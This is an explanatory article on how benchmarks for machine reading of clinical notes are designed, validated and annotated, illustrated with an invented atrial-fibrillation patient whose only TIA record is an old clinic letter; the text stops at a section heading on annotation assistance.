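# Evaluating machine reading of clinical text for medical decision support: benchmark design and its limits

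## Clinical notes, the programs that read them and the decisions they inform

Machine reading of clinical text is the use of software to find, code or summarize facts in clinical notes, the free text that clinicians write about their patients. One of its main uses is decision support, in which software gives a clinician information or advice for a decision about a particular patient. The newest systems rely on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt.

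Researchers test such software with benchmarks. A benchmark consists of test items (notes, or questions about notes), a reference label for each item (the answer counted as correct), and a rule for scoring the software's answers. Medical experts usually write or check the labels. A hospital that buys a system wants to know whether it will improve decisions about patients. A benchmark score is often the first evidence available, but it measures only how often the software agreed with the labels on the test items.

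### What a patient's record holds

The electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital file on a patient. Part of it is structured data, stored in fixed fields such as age, sex, laboratory values, prescriptions and diagnosis codes. The rest is mostly free-text notes. A doctor writes an admission note when the patient arrives and a progress note on each day of the stay. Surgeons, nurses, radiologists and staff who take phone calls add notes too. At the end, someone writes a discharge summary of the whole stay, with the diagnoses, course of events, medications, allergies and results. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* puts the free-text share of record data at about 80%.

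Diagnosis codes are not accurate enough to replace the notes for some conditions, so a person or a program has to read the text. Van Doorn, Brakenhoff and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases*, compared the codes of 2,363 Dutch general-practice patients with a manual reading of their complete files. All the patients had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the codes and the manual reading agreed at 0.90 for diabetes, 0.76 for an earlier stroke or similar event and only 0.56 for heart failure. Van Doorn and colleagues suggest that doctors forget to enter some codes and leave others in place for diseases they suspected but later ruled out.

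### A patient with one old letter

Take an invented patient, a 60-year-old man who comes into hospital in November 2026 with newly found atrial fibrillation. His doctors must decide whether to give him an anticoagulant, a blood thinner that lowers the risk of stroke and raises the risk of bleeding. Three entries in his record bear on the decision:

> Clinic letter, March 2017: 50M. 20 min of R arm weakness last month, fully resolved. Dx TIA. Clopidogrel started, stopped after rash.
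>
> Admission note, November 2026: 60M, palpitations for 2 days. ECG: AF. PMH nil. No HTN or DM. Father had stroke at 70. CXR: possible early pneumonia.
>
> Progress note, next day: PMH nil. No HTN or DM. AF, rate now controlled. Anticoagulate?

"Dx TIA" is a diagnosis of transient ischemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode that clears up by itself. Clopidogrel is an anti-clotting drug. "PMH nil" means no past medical history, HTN is hypertension, DM is diabetes and CXR is a chest X-ray. The admitting doctor did not know about the TIA, and the doctor on duty the next day copied the line. No diagnosis code records the episode and no later note repeats it. The TIA matters because it adds two points on CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the usual stroke-risk score in atrial fibrillation, raising this man's score from zero to the level at which an anticoagulant is clearly indicated.

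### What makes notes hard for a program

Clinicians are short of time, so they abbreviate. This rarely bothers colleagues in the same specialty, but a program that reads notes from every department has to choose between possible meanings. In *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, "MR" can be mister, mitral regurgitation (a leaking heart valve) or modified release (of a drug). "MS" can be morphine sulfate or multiple sclerosis, according to *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives*. One dictionary used by the software in *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* lists 5,794 meanings for 3,758 abbreviations. People make mistakes too. *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* cites a study in which general practitioners routinely misread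 six common abbreviations in summaries from their local hospital.

A program also has to read the words around a disease name. One that only searched the admission note for disease names would record that this man had hypertension, diabetes, pneumonia and a stroke. The doctor had ruled out hypertension and diabetes and was unsure about the pneumonia, and the stroke was the father's. The program would then recommend an anticoagulant because of the father's stroke. That recommendation happens to be right, so a test that checked only the final advice would pass the program.

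Clinical notes leave out some of what a reader needs. *Tasks as needs* (Lederman, Lederman and Verspoor, 2022) lists the timing of events and the information that a clinician would fill in without thinking among the persistent problems. For example, "PMH nil" may mean that the doctor asked and the patient could recall nothing, or that nobody looked.

Clinical notes often repeat text from the same patient's earlier notes. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) searched all 104 million notes that a Pennsylvania health system produced from 2015 to 2020 and marked every run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. Half of all the text (50.1%) was duplicate. The share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020, though part of that rise may be an artifact, because notes from the first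 year had few earlier notes in the data to match. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports a slower rise at another academic center, from a median of 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018.

Copied text can become out of date. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, had a reviewer check the copied passages in 173 intensive-care notes against the preceding day's orders, laboratory results and imaging reports. In 149 of the notes (86%), at least one copied passage was wrong or left something out. One note still described a patient as improving and coming off dobutamine, a heart drug, although the patient had since got worse and was back on it. A program therefore has poor evidence that a statement is true if all it has is repetition. The invented patient's record contains "PMH nil" twice and the TIA once, but both "nils" come from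 a single mistaken observation.

Records are also long, and their length varies widely. In the Pennsylvania data, the median record had 4,285 words, the mean was 16,826 and the longest had 6.6 million. Some notes add little new information. Telephone notes added an average of 42 new words each, so a reader would need ten or more of them to find 500 new words.

Developers have often coped by having the software read less. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early summarizer from Epic, the leading American vendor of record systems. It used the model GPT-4 with room for 8,192 tokens (pieces of text, mostly shorter than a word) for input and output together, less than half of the mean Pennsylvania record. Scout, an LLM search tool at Duke University's hospitals, once let users search the whole record. *Real-World Adoption, Use,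 and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a two-year window replaced this option between May and July 2026. The median search without a time limit had cost $1.51, against $0.13 for a search of the last 30 days. A two-year window excludes a letter from 2017, however well the model reads. In this respect copying would have helped the man, because a recent note would still include "TIA 2017" if somebody had carried it forward from note to note.

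### The reading tasks

Researchers have divided the problem of reading notes into separate tasks, each with its own benchmarks. The three entries above show the main tasks.

| Task | What the program has to do | Correct output for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | Find the words that name a disease, drug, test or other item | "TIA", "clopidogrel", "rash", "AF", "HTN", "DM", "stroke", "pneumonia" and so on |
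| Assertion status | Decide whether a condition is present, absent, possible, past or someone else's | AF present; HTN and DM absent; pneumonia possible; TIA past; stroke the father's |
| Normalization | Link each mention to its code in a standard medical vocabulary | "TIA" gets the same code as "transient ischemic attack" |
| Relation extraction | Connect two mentions and name the connection | Clopidogrel treats the TIA; the rash is a suspected side effect of clopidogrel |
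| Inference between sentences | Decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or neither | "Dx TIA" in 2017 contradicts "PMH nil" in 2026 |
| Question answering | Answer a question from the record | "Has he ever had a stroke or TIA?" Yes, a TIA in early 2017 |
| Summarization | Write a short account of the record | New AF in a 60-year-old man; TIA in 2017; no hypertension or diabetes; possible pneumonia |

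The tasks depend on one another. If a program recognizes "stroke" but gets the assertion status wrong, it passes a false fact to the next step. A summary that leaves out the TIA can mislead the doctor even if every sentence in it is correct.

*A Scoping Review of Publicly Available Language Tasks* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2021) covers 47 public tasks from 35 papers published from 2007 to 2021. Entity recognition was the most common kind, with 11 tasks, and in more than half of the 47, experts had labeled words or phrases rather than whole documents. Discharge summaries were the most common material, and the notes mostly came from single academic hospitals. Only 38% of the tasks had a stated relevance to clinical decisions, and none of the tasks in question answering, summarization or inference between sentences did. The choice of material matters for the man with the old letter, because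 a benchmark made of single discharge summaries cannot test whether a program finds one line in a letter from nine years earlier.

### From hand-written rules to models inside the record

Work on clinical text goes back to the 1960s. Early programs followed rules that people wrote by hand. One rule, quoted by Lederman and colleagues, gave a score of 0 whenever "normal", "good" or "clear" came before "breath sounds", so it would also give 0 to a patient with "no longer clear breath sounds". In 2006 the American i2b2 project began a series of shared tasks, in which many teams try their programs on the same notes and labels. In *Semantic computational analysis of anticoagulation use in atrial fibrillation*, Bean, Teo and colleagues (2019) computed stroke-risk scores from the notes of 10,030 patients at a London hospital, using software that recognized negation, past conditions and family history.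 On 40 patients, the software's agreement with two experts averaged 0.78, compared with 0.85 between the experts.

Models that learn a single task from labeled examples took over much of this work, and some projects still train them. *Pre-AF 13* (2026) uses separate models for drug names, thickening of the heart muscle and narrowed leg arteries. As late as 2022, Lederman and colleagues wrote that hospitals rarely deployed such systems.

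LLMs changed that quickly, since one model can attempt every task in the table on request. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year before, and 61% had integrated it with the record. Most of this generative AI is software that drafts notes from recorded conversations. But a third of hospitals used AI to summarize charts for handovers between nurses, and 54% used AI of some kind for decision support.

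Yuksel (2025) counted 1,028 users of a built-in assistant at a European university hospital within five months. They used it mostly to look things up and prepare summaries. Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts in July 2026. In August, a Louisiana health system became the first to switch on Epic's new tool for outpatient visits, which pulls information from the record (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). By September, hospital executives were weighing a link between Epic and ChatGPT (Bruce, 2026, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*).

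### From text to treatment

Between a line in a note and a pill there are several steps:

note text → extracted fact → score or advice → clinician's decision → treatment

For the invented patient, the program has to find "TIA" in the 2017 letter and record it as a past event of his own. A formula then adds two points to his stroke risk score, and the software tells the doctor that the patient probably needs an anticoagulant. Well-made software also links to the letter. The doctor asks the patient about the weak arm, considers his risk of bleeding and decides whether to write the prescription. Errors can occur at any of these steps. Scout is designed to stop before recommending treatment. It answers questions about the record and cites the source of each claim.

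Benchmarks usually score the extracted facts, commonly with F1, which combines precision (the share of the reported facts that are correct) with recall (the share of the facts in the text that the program found). A good F1 does not guarantee that the next step goes well. Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, measured both steps with eleven LLMs and 30 invented patients, using a score for the ten-year risk of a first heart attack or stroke. F1 for extraction was between 0.97 and 0.99, but the best model's agreement with the experts on the final risk category was only 0.69, on a scale that also runs up to 1. For the 20 patients to whom the score applied, the researchers also fed the models' extracted values into a spreadsheet to calculate the risk. Agreement then rose to between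 0.85 and 0.90 for every model, which indicates that the models' mistakes were mainly in calculation rather than extraction.

The cases were also easy to read. Each was a single text of 100 to 200 words, with no passages copied forward from earlier notes and no details to find in old letters, so the near-perfect F1 is weak evidence of performance on real records. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) is closer to clinical practice because it uses questions about patients' long-term records. Several models retrieved the facts accurately, but clinically significant errors remained.

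In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to extract facts from real discharge letters of patients with atrial fibrillation in Berlin, and an ordinary program to compute the stroke-risk score. Among 142 patients whose doctors had recorded a score, the system correctly identified 11 with a clear need for an anticoagulant that the doctors' assessment had missed. Both the system and the doctors missed two more. The analysis was retrospective and changed nobody's treatment. The system also read only one letter per patient, the one that followed a heart procedure, so it would have missed a TIA that appeared only in a letter from years before.

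## Choosing what the benchmark should measure

The Berlin system's limit of one letter per patient was a design choice, and benchmark designers make similar choices before anyone labels a note. They choose which decision the software should inform, which facts that decision depends on, and which patients and notes to include. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later, because a benchmark built on the wrong notes measures the wrong ability, however accurate its labels are.

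### Working back from the decision

For the man with new atrial fibrillation, the decision is whether to start an anticoagulant. CHA₂DS₂-VASc gives points for heart failure, hypertension, age, diabetes, an earlier stroke or TIA, disease of the arteries and, in its original version, female sex. His doctors also need to know about earlier bleeding, kidney function and other drugs, and whether he has a mechanical heart valve, since the newer anticoagulants are unsafe for people who do. Some of these facts require no reading of notes at all:

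| Fact | Where it usually is | What a test of reading has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex | Structured fields | Nothing |
| Kidney function | Laboratory values | Nothing |
| Earlier stroke or TIA | Letters and summaries, sometimes many years old | Single mentions in long records; strokes of relatives |
| Heart failure | Notes and heart-scan reports; diagnosis codes are unreliable | Suspected as well as confirmed disease |
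| Earlier bleeding | Discharge summaries, emergency notes | Minor and serious bleeds, with dates |
| Mechanical heart valve | Operation notes, old letters | Tissue valves as well as mechanical ones |

Lederman and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly chosen tasks that are easy to define and score, such as extracting smoking status, and then mentioned their clinical value as a motivation. The task becomes an end in itself. Lederman and colleagues call this approach "tasks as decisions". They prefer "tasks as needs", where researchers ask what a clinician has to know to make a decision and then build software that finds it.

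Lederman and colleagues use the example of discharging a patient with heart failure. Two research groups had written programs that searched notes for signs of trouble at home. One program looked for phrases such as "skips medicines" and "excessive fluid intake", the other for drug abuse, unstable housing and poor social support. Both groups then used the results to model which patients would come back to the hospital. Lederman and colleagues think such phrases are worth finding, but they object to using them to predict readmission. Readmission also depends on factors that may never appear in the notes, such as nurse staffing and the coordination of care after discharge. And a doctor who has four people waiting in the emergency room wants to know how to make this discharge safe, which a probability of readmission does little to show.

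They propose a simple tally instead. The clinician picks the factors that matter, the program searches the notes for evidence on each one, and the screen shows how many count for and against discharge. The clinician still makes the decision.

This essay sketches a tool but doesn't test whether it would help anyone. Its main example is IBM's Watson Health, which cost at least $5 billion and produced almost nothing that hospitals use, but Watson Health also had other problems, including poor connections to record systems. Hospital staff's use of LLMs since then fits the argument fairly well, since users at one European hospital mostly looked things up and prepared summaries. But the line between a need and a decision is less sharp than the two labels suggest. The Berlin system computed a stroke-risk score, which is close to advice, yet a doctor could still check each fact used to calculate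 it.

The distinction changes what counts as a correct answer. A program that relied on the father's stroke would pass an item such as "Should this man take an anticoagulant?" It would fail "List every stroke or TIA this patient has had, with date and source", because the correct answer is a TIA in early 2017, from the clinic letter.

### How far benchmarks are from clinicians' work

In *Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs*, Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues (2022) measured the mismatch between benchmarks and clinical work. They searched the literature up to November 2020 and catalogued 450 datasets for medical language software. Of these, 205 met their definition of a benchmark, which required that other researchers could obtain the data and that the scoring method was clear. They rated 135 benchmarks as clinically relevant. Only 18 of these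 (13%) posed a task that occurs in clinical work, such as answering a doctor's question from a patient's record. The other 117 tested a component that such work might use, such as extracting information from a document.

They then compared the catalogue with an earlier survey of the work that healthcare staff would most like to automate. Of the 15 most wanted activities that language software might help with, 11 had no directly relevant benchmark. These included developing treatment plans and verifying the accuracy of patient information, which somebody needed to do for a man with "PMH nil" in two notes and a TIA in a third. Gathering information from patient histories had one direct benchmark and nine indirect ones, while processing medical images, the least wanted of the 15, had nine direct and 24 indirect.

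The catalogue probably understates what researchers had tested, because much hospital research uses private records that nobody else can obtain. It also predates LLMs. Some newer benchmarks do start from clinicians' work, though this is still uncommon. *PhysicianBench* (2026) consists of 100 tasks from real consultation cases. Doctors wrote up the tasks, other doctors reviewed them, and the software has to carry them out inside a working record system. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rated 56 medical LLM benchmarks on 46 criteria and found highly realistic clinical scenarios in 21 of them. Half did not follow any formal medical standard, such as the usual disease codes, and 19 scored only a single dimension, such as accuracy. These figures are approximate, since an LLM gave the first ratings, three researchers corrected them, and all of them used only public documents.

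### Which patients and which notes

The way a benchmark samples clinical notes determines which failures it can reveal. In a hypothetical hospital, 10% of patients with atrial fibrillation have had a stroke or TIA, and for one in ten of those, the only mention is in a letter more than two years old. A random sample of 200 patients with atrial fibrillation would include about two such cases. A program that never read letters older than two years could answer "Has this patient ever had a stroke or TIA?" correctly for all the other patients and score about 99%.

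If the researchers deliberately added 50 more of these cases, the same program would get 198 of 250 right, or 79%, and the researchers would see the problem. They would have to report the random and added cases separately, because the 79% would not estimate accuracy across the hospital, where such cases are much rarer.

Few benchmarks involve this much planning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from all fields. Only 17% used any random sampling, and 12% took their items solely from datasets that happened to be at hand. Gao and colleagues reviewed 35 papers on clinical text, none of which gave a reason for its sample size. Chen and colleagues judged 37 of the 56 medical benchmarks they assessed to be insufficiently diverse or representative.

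Benchmarks for clinical notes very often use MIMIC, a database of records from one academic hospital in Boston. Fifteen of the 47 public tasks in Gao and colleagues' review used it, more than any other source. The main reason is privacy law. Before a hospital can share notes with outsiders, it has to remove whatever identifies the patients, which requires a data warehouse and specialist staff. Few hospitals outside the large academic centers have these. MIMIC's creators had already done this work, so researchers without a hospital of their own could simply apply for access. Teams that use the same notes can also compare their results directly.

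One drawback is that much of the field's evidence comes from one place, with its own templates, abbreviations and patients. Gao and colleagues point out that doctors in training write many of the notes at academic hospitals, whereas many community hospitals have no trainees. MIMIC-III, for years the standard version, covers critical care. A man with palpitations and a controlled heart rate would normally be on an ordinary ward, and a critical-care database is unlikely to contain a clinic letter from nine years before.

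The type of note matters too. Discharge summaries, the most common type in the review, are detailed and convenient, but doctors write them at the end of the stay, after they have decided about the anticoagulant, and the summary may well list the drug. If a program reads "discharged on apixaban" (a common anticoagulant) and concludes that the patient needs an anticoagulant, the result doesn't show how well it would have done on the second day. Gao and colleagues recommend emergency notes, radiology reports and daily progress notes for software that has to work during the stay.

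Some well-known benchmarks of medical language contain few clinical notes or none. BLUE, a collection of ten datasets from 2019, mixed notes with abstracts of research articles; one of its note datasets was MedNLI, which tests inference between sentences. BLURB, which followed in 2020 with 13 datasets, drew on biomedical literature only. Researchers write abstracts in full sentences for strangers, and editors check them, whereas clinical notes are unedited and may contain text such as "PMH nil. No HTN or DM." A high BLURB score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read hospital notes. An average over all of BLUE is also hard to interpret, because a model could raise it by improving on abstracts alone.

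### Criterion, content and construct validity

Psychologists have dealt with this sort of problem for much longer, because nobody can observe intelligence or depression directly. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, apply psychologists' methods to medical benchmarks. The classical theory, from the 1950s, has three parts.

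Criterion validity is how well the score predicts a measure of success outside the test. For a set of questions about stroke history, the criterion might be the software's accuracy on the complete records of next month's patients.

Content validity is how well a test's items represent everything the test is meant to cover. Alaa and colleagues cite a 1982 review of a standard depression questionnaire. The questionnaire covered six of the nine official criteria for depression well and two partly, and left out agitation. A benchmark for the anticoagulant decision would have the same defect if it had hundreds of items on strokes and none on bleeding.

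Construct validity concerns why scores differ. If one program beats another on the stroke questions, it should be because it reads histories better, not because the other program found the right facts but put them in the wrong format. Researchers check that scores agree with other measures of the same ability and do not rise and fall with measures of unrelated abilities. Modern theorists also count criterion and content validity as evidence for construct validity, so the term now covers the whole question of whether a test measures what its makers claim.

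Such evidence is often missing. Bean and colleagues found it in 53% of their 445 benchmark papers, and that was by a generous standard that accepted an argument that the tasks came from real life.

### An exam compared with real notes

Alaa and colleagues tried these methods on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams. The 100 most cited papers on medical LLMs used MedQA more often than any other test. Researchers commonly take a high score to mean that a model has medical knowledge. If that is right, a model that correctly answers a question about a disease should also do well with real patients for whom the same knowledge matters.

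To find such patients, the team classified the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis and converted it to a standard code. They then searched the notes of a large academic hospital for ten progress notes with that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", where doctors set out their conclusions. The model had to reach the decision the doctors had recorded. The team calculated both plain accuracy and conditional accuracy, which is how often a model was right on the real cases that matched the exam questions it had answered correctly. Conditional accuracy would be close to 1 if the exam perfectly predicted performance on real cases.

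| Model | Accuracy on the exam | Accuracy on the notes | On notes whose exam question it got right | On notes whose exam question it got wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
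| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

The last column is not in the paper. It follows from the other three, assuming every question had the same number of notes, and its values are approximate because of rounding.

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 0.71 on the exam to 0.28 on the notes, while Llama 3's fell from 0.54 to 0.48. Alaa and colleagues describe the relation between exam and note accuracy as modest, but across these seven models it is weaker, with a correlation of about −0.06, or 0.18 without GPT-4. Seven models are too few for a firm estimate, but a hospital that had chosen among them by exam score would have picked PMY MedLlama or GPT-4 and missed the model that was most accurate on its notes.

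Within a single model, though, exam results predicted accuracy on notes better than Alaa and colleagues suggest. They see little improvement when they compare the conditional accuracy with the model's overall accuracy on notes, but the overall figure already includes the notes that go with correct exam answers. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. PMY MedLlama was right on 45% of the notes when it had answered the exam question correctly and on roughly 9% when it had not, while for GPT-4 there was almost no difference. So for several models the exam gave some indication of which topics they would handle well, perhaps partly because common diseases are easier in both settings, but it gave almost no indication of which model was best.

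The experiment has serious weaknesses, several of which Alaa and colleagues admit. The matching is rough. If the answer to an exam question is apixaban for atrial fibrillation, the search could return a patient who takes apixaban for a clot in the leg, or one who has taken it for years and is in hospital for something else. Neither case requires the knowledge that the exam question tested. The exam is also multiple choice, unlike the task on the notes, and every model's exam accuracy fell as the number of choices went up, so part of the drop is due to format. GPT-4 often gave no answer at all on the real notes, so its 0.28 may partly reflect refusals. The paper's text also ranks GPT-4 first on MedQA, although its table gives PMY MedLlama a higher score.

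To check content validity, the team used software to extract medical concepts from the exam questions and from real notes, and sorted both into 15 clinical situations. Real notes contained far more concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision at hand. The exam also had too many questions about diagnosis relative to treatment. That is a drawback for studying anticoagulant decisions, because the ECG already shows atrial fibrillation and the difficult part is deciding how to treat it.

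### What has changed since

All seven models are old now, and MedQA is no longer difficult. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September 2026 Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, became the first to answer every question correctly. Darwin is a research preview for partner institutions and academic researchers, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of 30 public medical benchmarks, describes the older exam-style collections as mostly saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

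Language models still struggle to apply medical knowledge, even though their exam scores have improved. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten recent models 319 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines, and every model got at least 311 right. They also gave the models 365 real laboratory reports with a little clinical context but no diagnosis. Doctors had listed weighted points for each ideal answer, and an answer with a safety-critical error earned nothing. On this task, the models earned between 18% and 45% of the available points. They averaged 77% for picking out the relevant information but only 16% for giving the recommendation the doctors wanted.

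The two tests also differed in format, and Zhao and colleagues warn that difficulty alone may not explain the drop. The guideline questions were multiple-choice, while the reports called for free text. Some marks also required the model to name a source for the rule it applied, so a sensible answer without a citation lost them. The reports were Chinese-language laboratory reports, which are tidier than notes. The result is still relevant to the anticoagulant decision, because a model may know that a TIA adds two points but fail to mention it when nobody has asked about stroke risk.

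### Why researchers keep using benchmarks

Alaa and colleagues stop short of abandoning benchmarks in favor of measuring whether software improves decisions in a hospital. Testing clinical usefulness generally requires running a model inside a health system, which most researchers cannot arrange. Simulated patients are also constructed tests, with validity problems of their own. Of the comparisons that another team can repeat, benchmarks still take the fewest resources. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) adds that they reveal failures early and help track progress over time, as long as nobody applies the results beyond the abilities tested. A hospital with five candidate programs can run all of them on the same 250 records and discard the ones that cannot find a TIA before any clinician has to rely on them.

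Alaa and colleagues would like each hospital to check how well scores on a public benchmark predict performance on its own records, and to publish only the result so that no notes leave the hospital. Developers could then prefer benchmarks that had predicted performance well at hospitals like the ones they sell to. But the check takes a lot of work, because a hospital needs its own cases with trustworthy answers, and assembling those is much of the work of building a private benchmark.

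*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) suggests a standard form called a BenchmarkCard. On it, the benchmark's designers state who wrote the items, whether each item contains all the necessary information, whether the software or a person makes the final decision, and what outcome they measured. A hospital then marks which answers hold for its own use. A hospital that wants to search ten years of letters would see at once that a benchmark made of single discharge summaries doesn't match its use.

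Raman and colleagues also estimate how much a better-designed benchmark could achieve. They reanalyzed a study in which LLMs identified the medical condition in 95% of cases when given doctors' complete descriptions, but in only 34% when participants used them as assistants. Accuracy fell to 83% when the participants' own wording replaced the doctors', and to 64% when a conversation replaced the single prompt. A benchmark could include both conditions. Raman and colleagues attribute the remaining 30-point drop to what people did with the software's answers, which no set of test items can capture. The study concerned conversations rather than notes, so the split may well differ for a doctor reading a summary of a patient's record.

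## Annotating notes and measuring agreement between experts

After designers choose the patients and notes, annotators follow written guidelines to mark words in each note or answer questions about it. Their work becomes the benchmark's reference labels, which are treated as the correct answers. Organizers usually remove the patients' identities, draft the guidelines, try them on a few notes and revise them. Then two people annotate every note independently, a third settles their disagreements, and the organizers freeze the labels.

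The 2010 i2b2/VA challenge, which i2b2 ran with the US Department of Veterans Affairs, is a useful model because one of its organizers studied how annotators produced the labels. *Evaluating the Effects of Noninteractive and Machine-Assisted Interactive Manual Clinical Text Annotation* (South, 2014) reports the hours annotation took, the annotators' disagreements, and interviews with all 12 of them.

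### The 2010 i2b2/VA task

The organizers collected 826 notes (626 discharge summaries and 200 progress notes) from three American hospital groups. They released 349 for training and held back 477 for the test. Programs had to find every medical problem, test and treatment (the "concepts"), give each problem one of six assertion values, and name the relations between concepts.

| Assertion value | Example | Agreement between annotators |
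|---|---|---|
| Present | "ECG: AF" | 0.90 |
| Absent | "No HTN or DM" | 0.94 |
| Possible | "possible early pneumonia" | 0.61 |
| Conditional (only in some circumstances) | "breathless on stairs" | 0.46 |
| Hypothetical (may arise later) | "return if chest pain recurs" | 0.79 |
| Someone else's | "Father had stroke at 70" | 0.88 |

The examples are invented, and most come from the notes of the man with atrial fibrillation. The agreement figures are South's. They use a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and cover only problems that both annotators found.

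This label set has no value for past conditions, so the benchmark cannot test whether a program identifies the man's TIA as nine years old. Relations also count only within a sentence, according to *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives*. "Clopidogrel started, stopped after rash" would qualify as a treatment causing a problem, but the link between clopidogrel and the TIA would not count because "Dx TIA" is a separate sentence.

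The best program of 2010, by de Bruijn and colleagues, found concepts with an F1 of 0.85, counting only exact matches. HyperAI's *Clinical Concept Extraction On 2010 I2B2Va* lists later results, including 0.90 for a version of BERT, a language model from 2018. Both scores are dated, because they come from before today's LLMs and the corpus has shrunk. *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* reports that the Pittsburgh notes are no longer available, which leaves 170 notes for training and 256 for testing.

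### Removing identities and writing the rules

Annotators found that the way hospitals removed identifying details changed how easy the 2010 notes were to read. Some notes had realistic substitutes for names, and others had bare placeholders. Dates need particular care, because if software shifted the dates on the man's clinic letter and his admission note by different amounts, the nine years between them could become two.

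The guidelines need rules for many small questions, such as whether "myocardial infarction" is one condition or a condition plus a part of the body. Roberts, Gaizauskas and colleagues (2009), in *Building a semantically annotated corpus of clinical texts*, ran five pilot rounds on records from a London cancer hospital, using 31 documents in all. In each round, two clinicians separately annotated a few documents and noted where the rules were unclear. The team then listed the differences, discussed them and rewrote the rules. Most changes were clarifications or new examples, but some were larger. For instance, the team added a label for test results after finding that a test does not always lead to a named condition.

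Annotators also need a rule for how much text to mark. In "20 min of R arm weakness last month", one annotator might mark "R arm weakness" and another the whole phrase. In 2010, agreement on concepts was 0.85 when the marked words had to match exactly and 0.91 when they only had to overlap, so about 40% of the disagreement was about where a phrase began or ended. Marking either phrase in the example would give the same stroke-risk score, so a benchmark for the anticoagulant decision should accept overlaps.

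Annotators also need enough context. South had some annotate whole notes and others annotate separate sentences. Those who worked on whole notes took 9.7 seconds per annotation, compared with 13.2 for the others, and their assertion values were slightly closer to the final ones (F1 of 0.86 versus 0.84).

Annotation rules should be final before the main work begins. In 2010 they were not, and annotators complained that rules they had already learned kept changing. The annotators were also still learning the task, as their F1 for concepts, measured against the final labels, rose from 0.82 to 0.87 over the first ten batches of notes, and their F1 for assertions took about 15 batches to level off. Practice on notes outside the benchmark avoids some of these problems. In *Natural language processing for automated annotation of medication mentions in primary care*, two medical students compared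 results after each small block of transcripts and started on the full set once their agreement had passed 80%.

### Choosing the annotators

Doctors are the obvious choice to annotate clinical notes, but they are expensive and hard to keep. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* reports that ten of its fifteen clinician annotators quit and that labeling 300 samples took around 15 months.

The i2b2/VA organizers hired 12 annotators, four of whom had no clinical background. The other eight included nurses, nursing students, a respiratory therapist and a pharmacy graduate. The work took 1,378 paid hours, or about 1.7 hours per note. Some hospitals also employ trained abstractors, who read records to fill in disease registries.

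A year earlier, i2b2 had asked the competing teams themselves to mark drugs in discharge summaries, with details such as dose and frequency. *Community annotation experiment for ground truth generation for the i2b2 medication challenge* (2010) describes the design. Each participant annotated ten summaries, people from two different teams read each summary, and somebody from a third team resolved the disagreements. The labels had F1 scores above 0.90 against labels from experts, and the participants agreed with one another about as well as the experts did. This is good evidence that such teams can reliably label facts written out in the text, as doses usually are, but much weaker evidence that they can reliably make judgments such as whether a bleed was serious.

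In a smaller comparison, Roberts and colleagues gave the same documents to a clinician, a biologist with some linguistics and a computational linguist, none of whom had helped write the guidelines or had much training in them. The biologist and the linguist came closer to the consensus labels than the clinician. The linguist found more of the links that grammar signals, while the clinician found more of those that require medical knowledge. With only one person from each background, the ranking may reflect the individuals rather than their professions, but the difference in what they found is plausible. For an anticoagulant benchmark, a trained student could mark every mention of "stroke" or "TIA", but a doctor would have to decide whether 20 minutes of arm weakness, recorded without a diagnosis, was a TIA.

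### Showing annotators a program's suggestions

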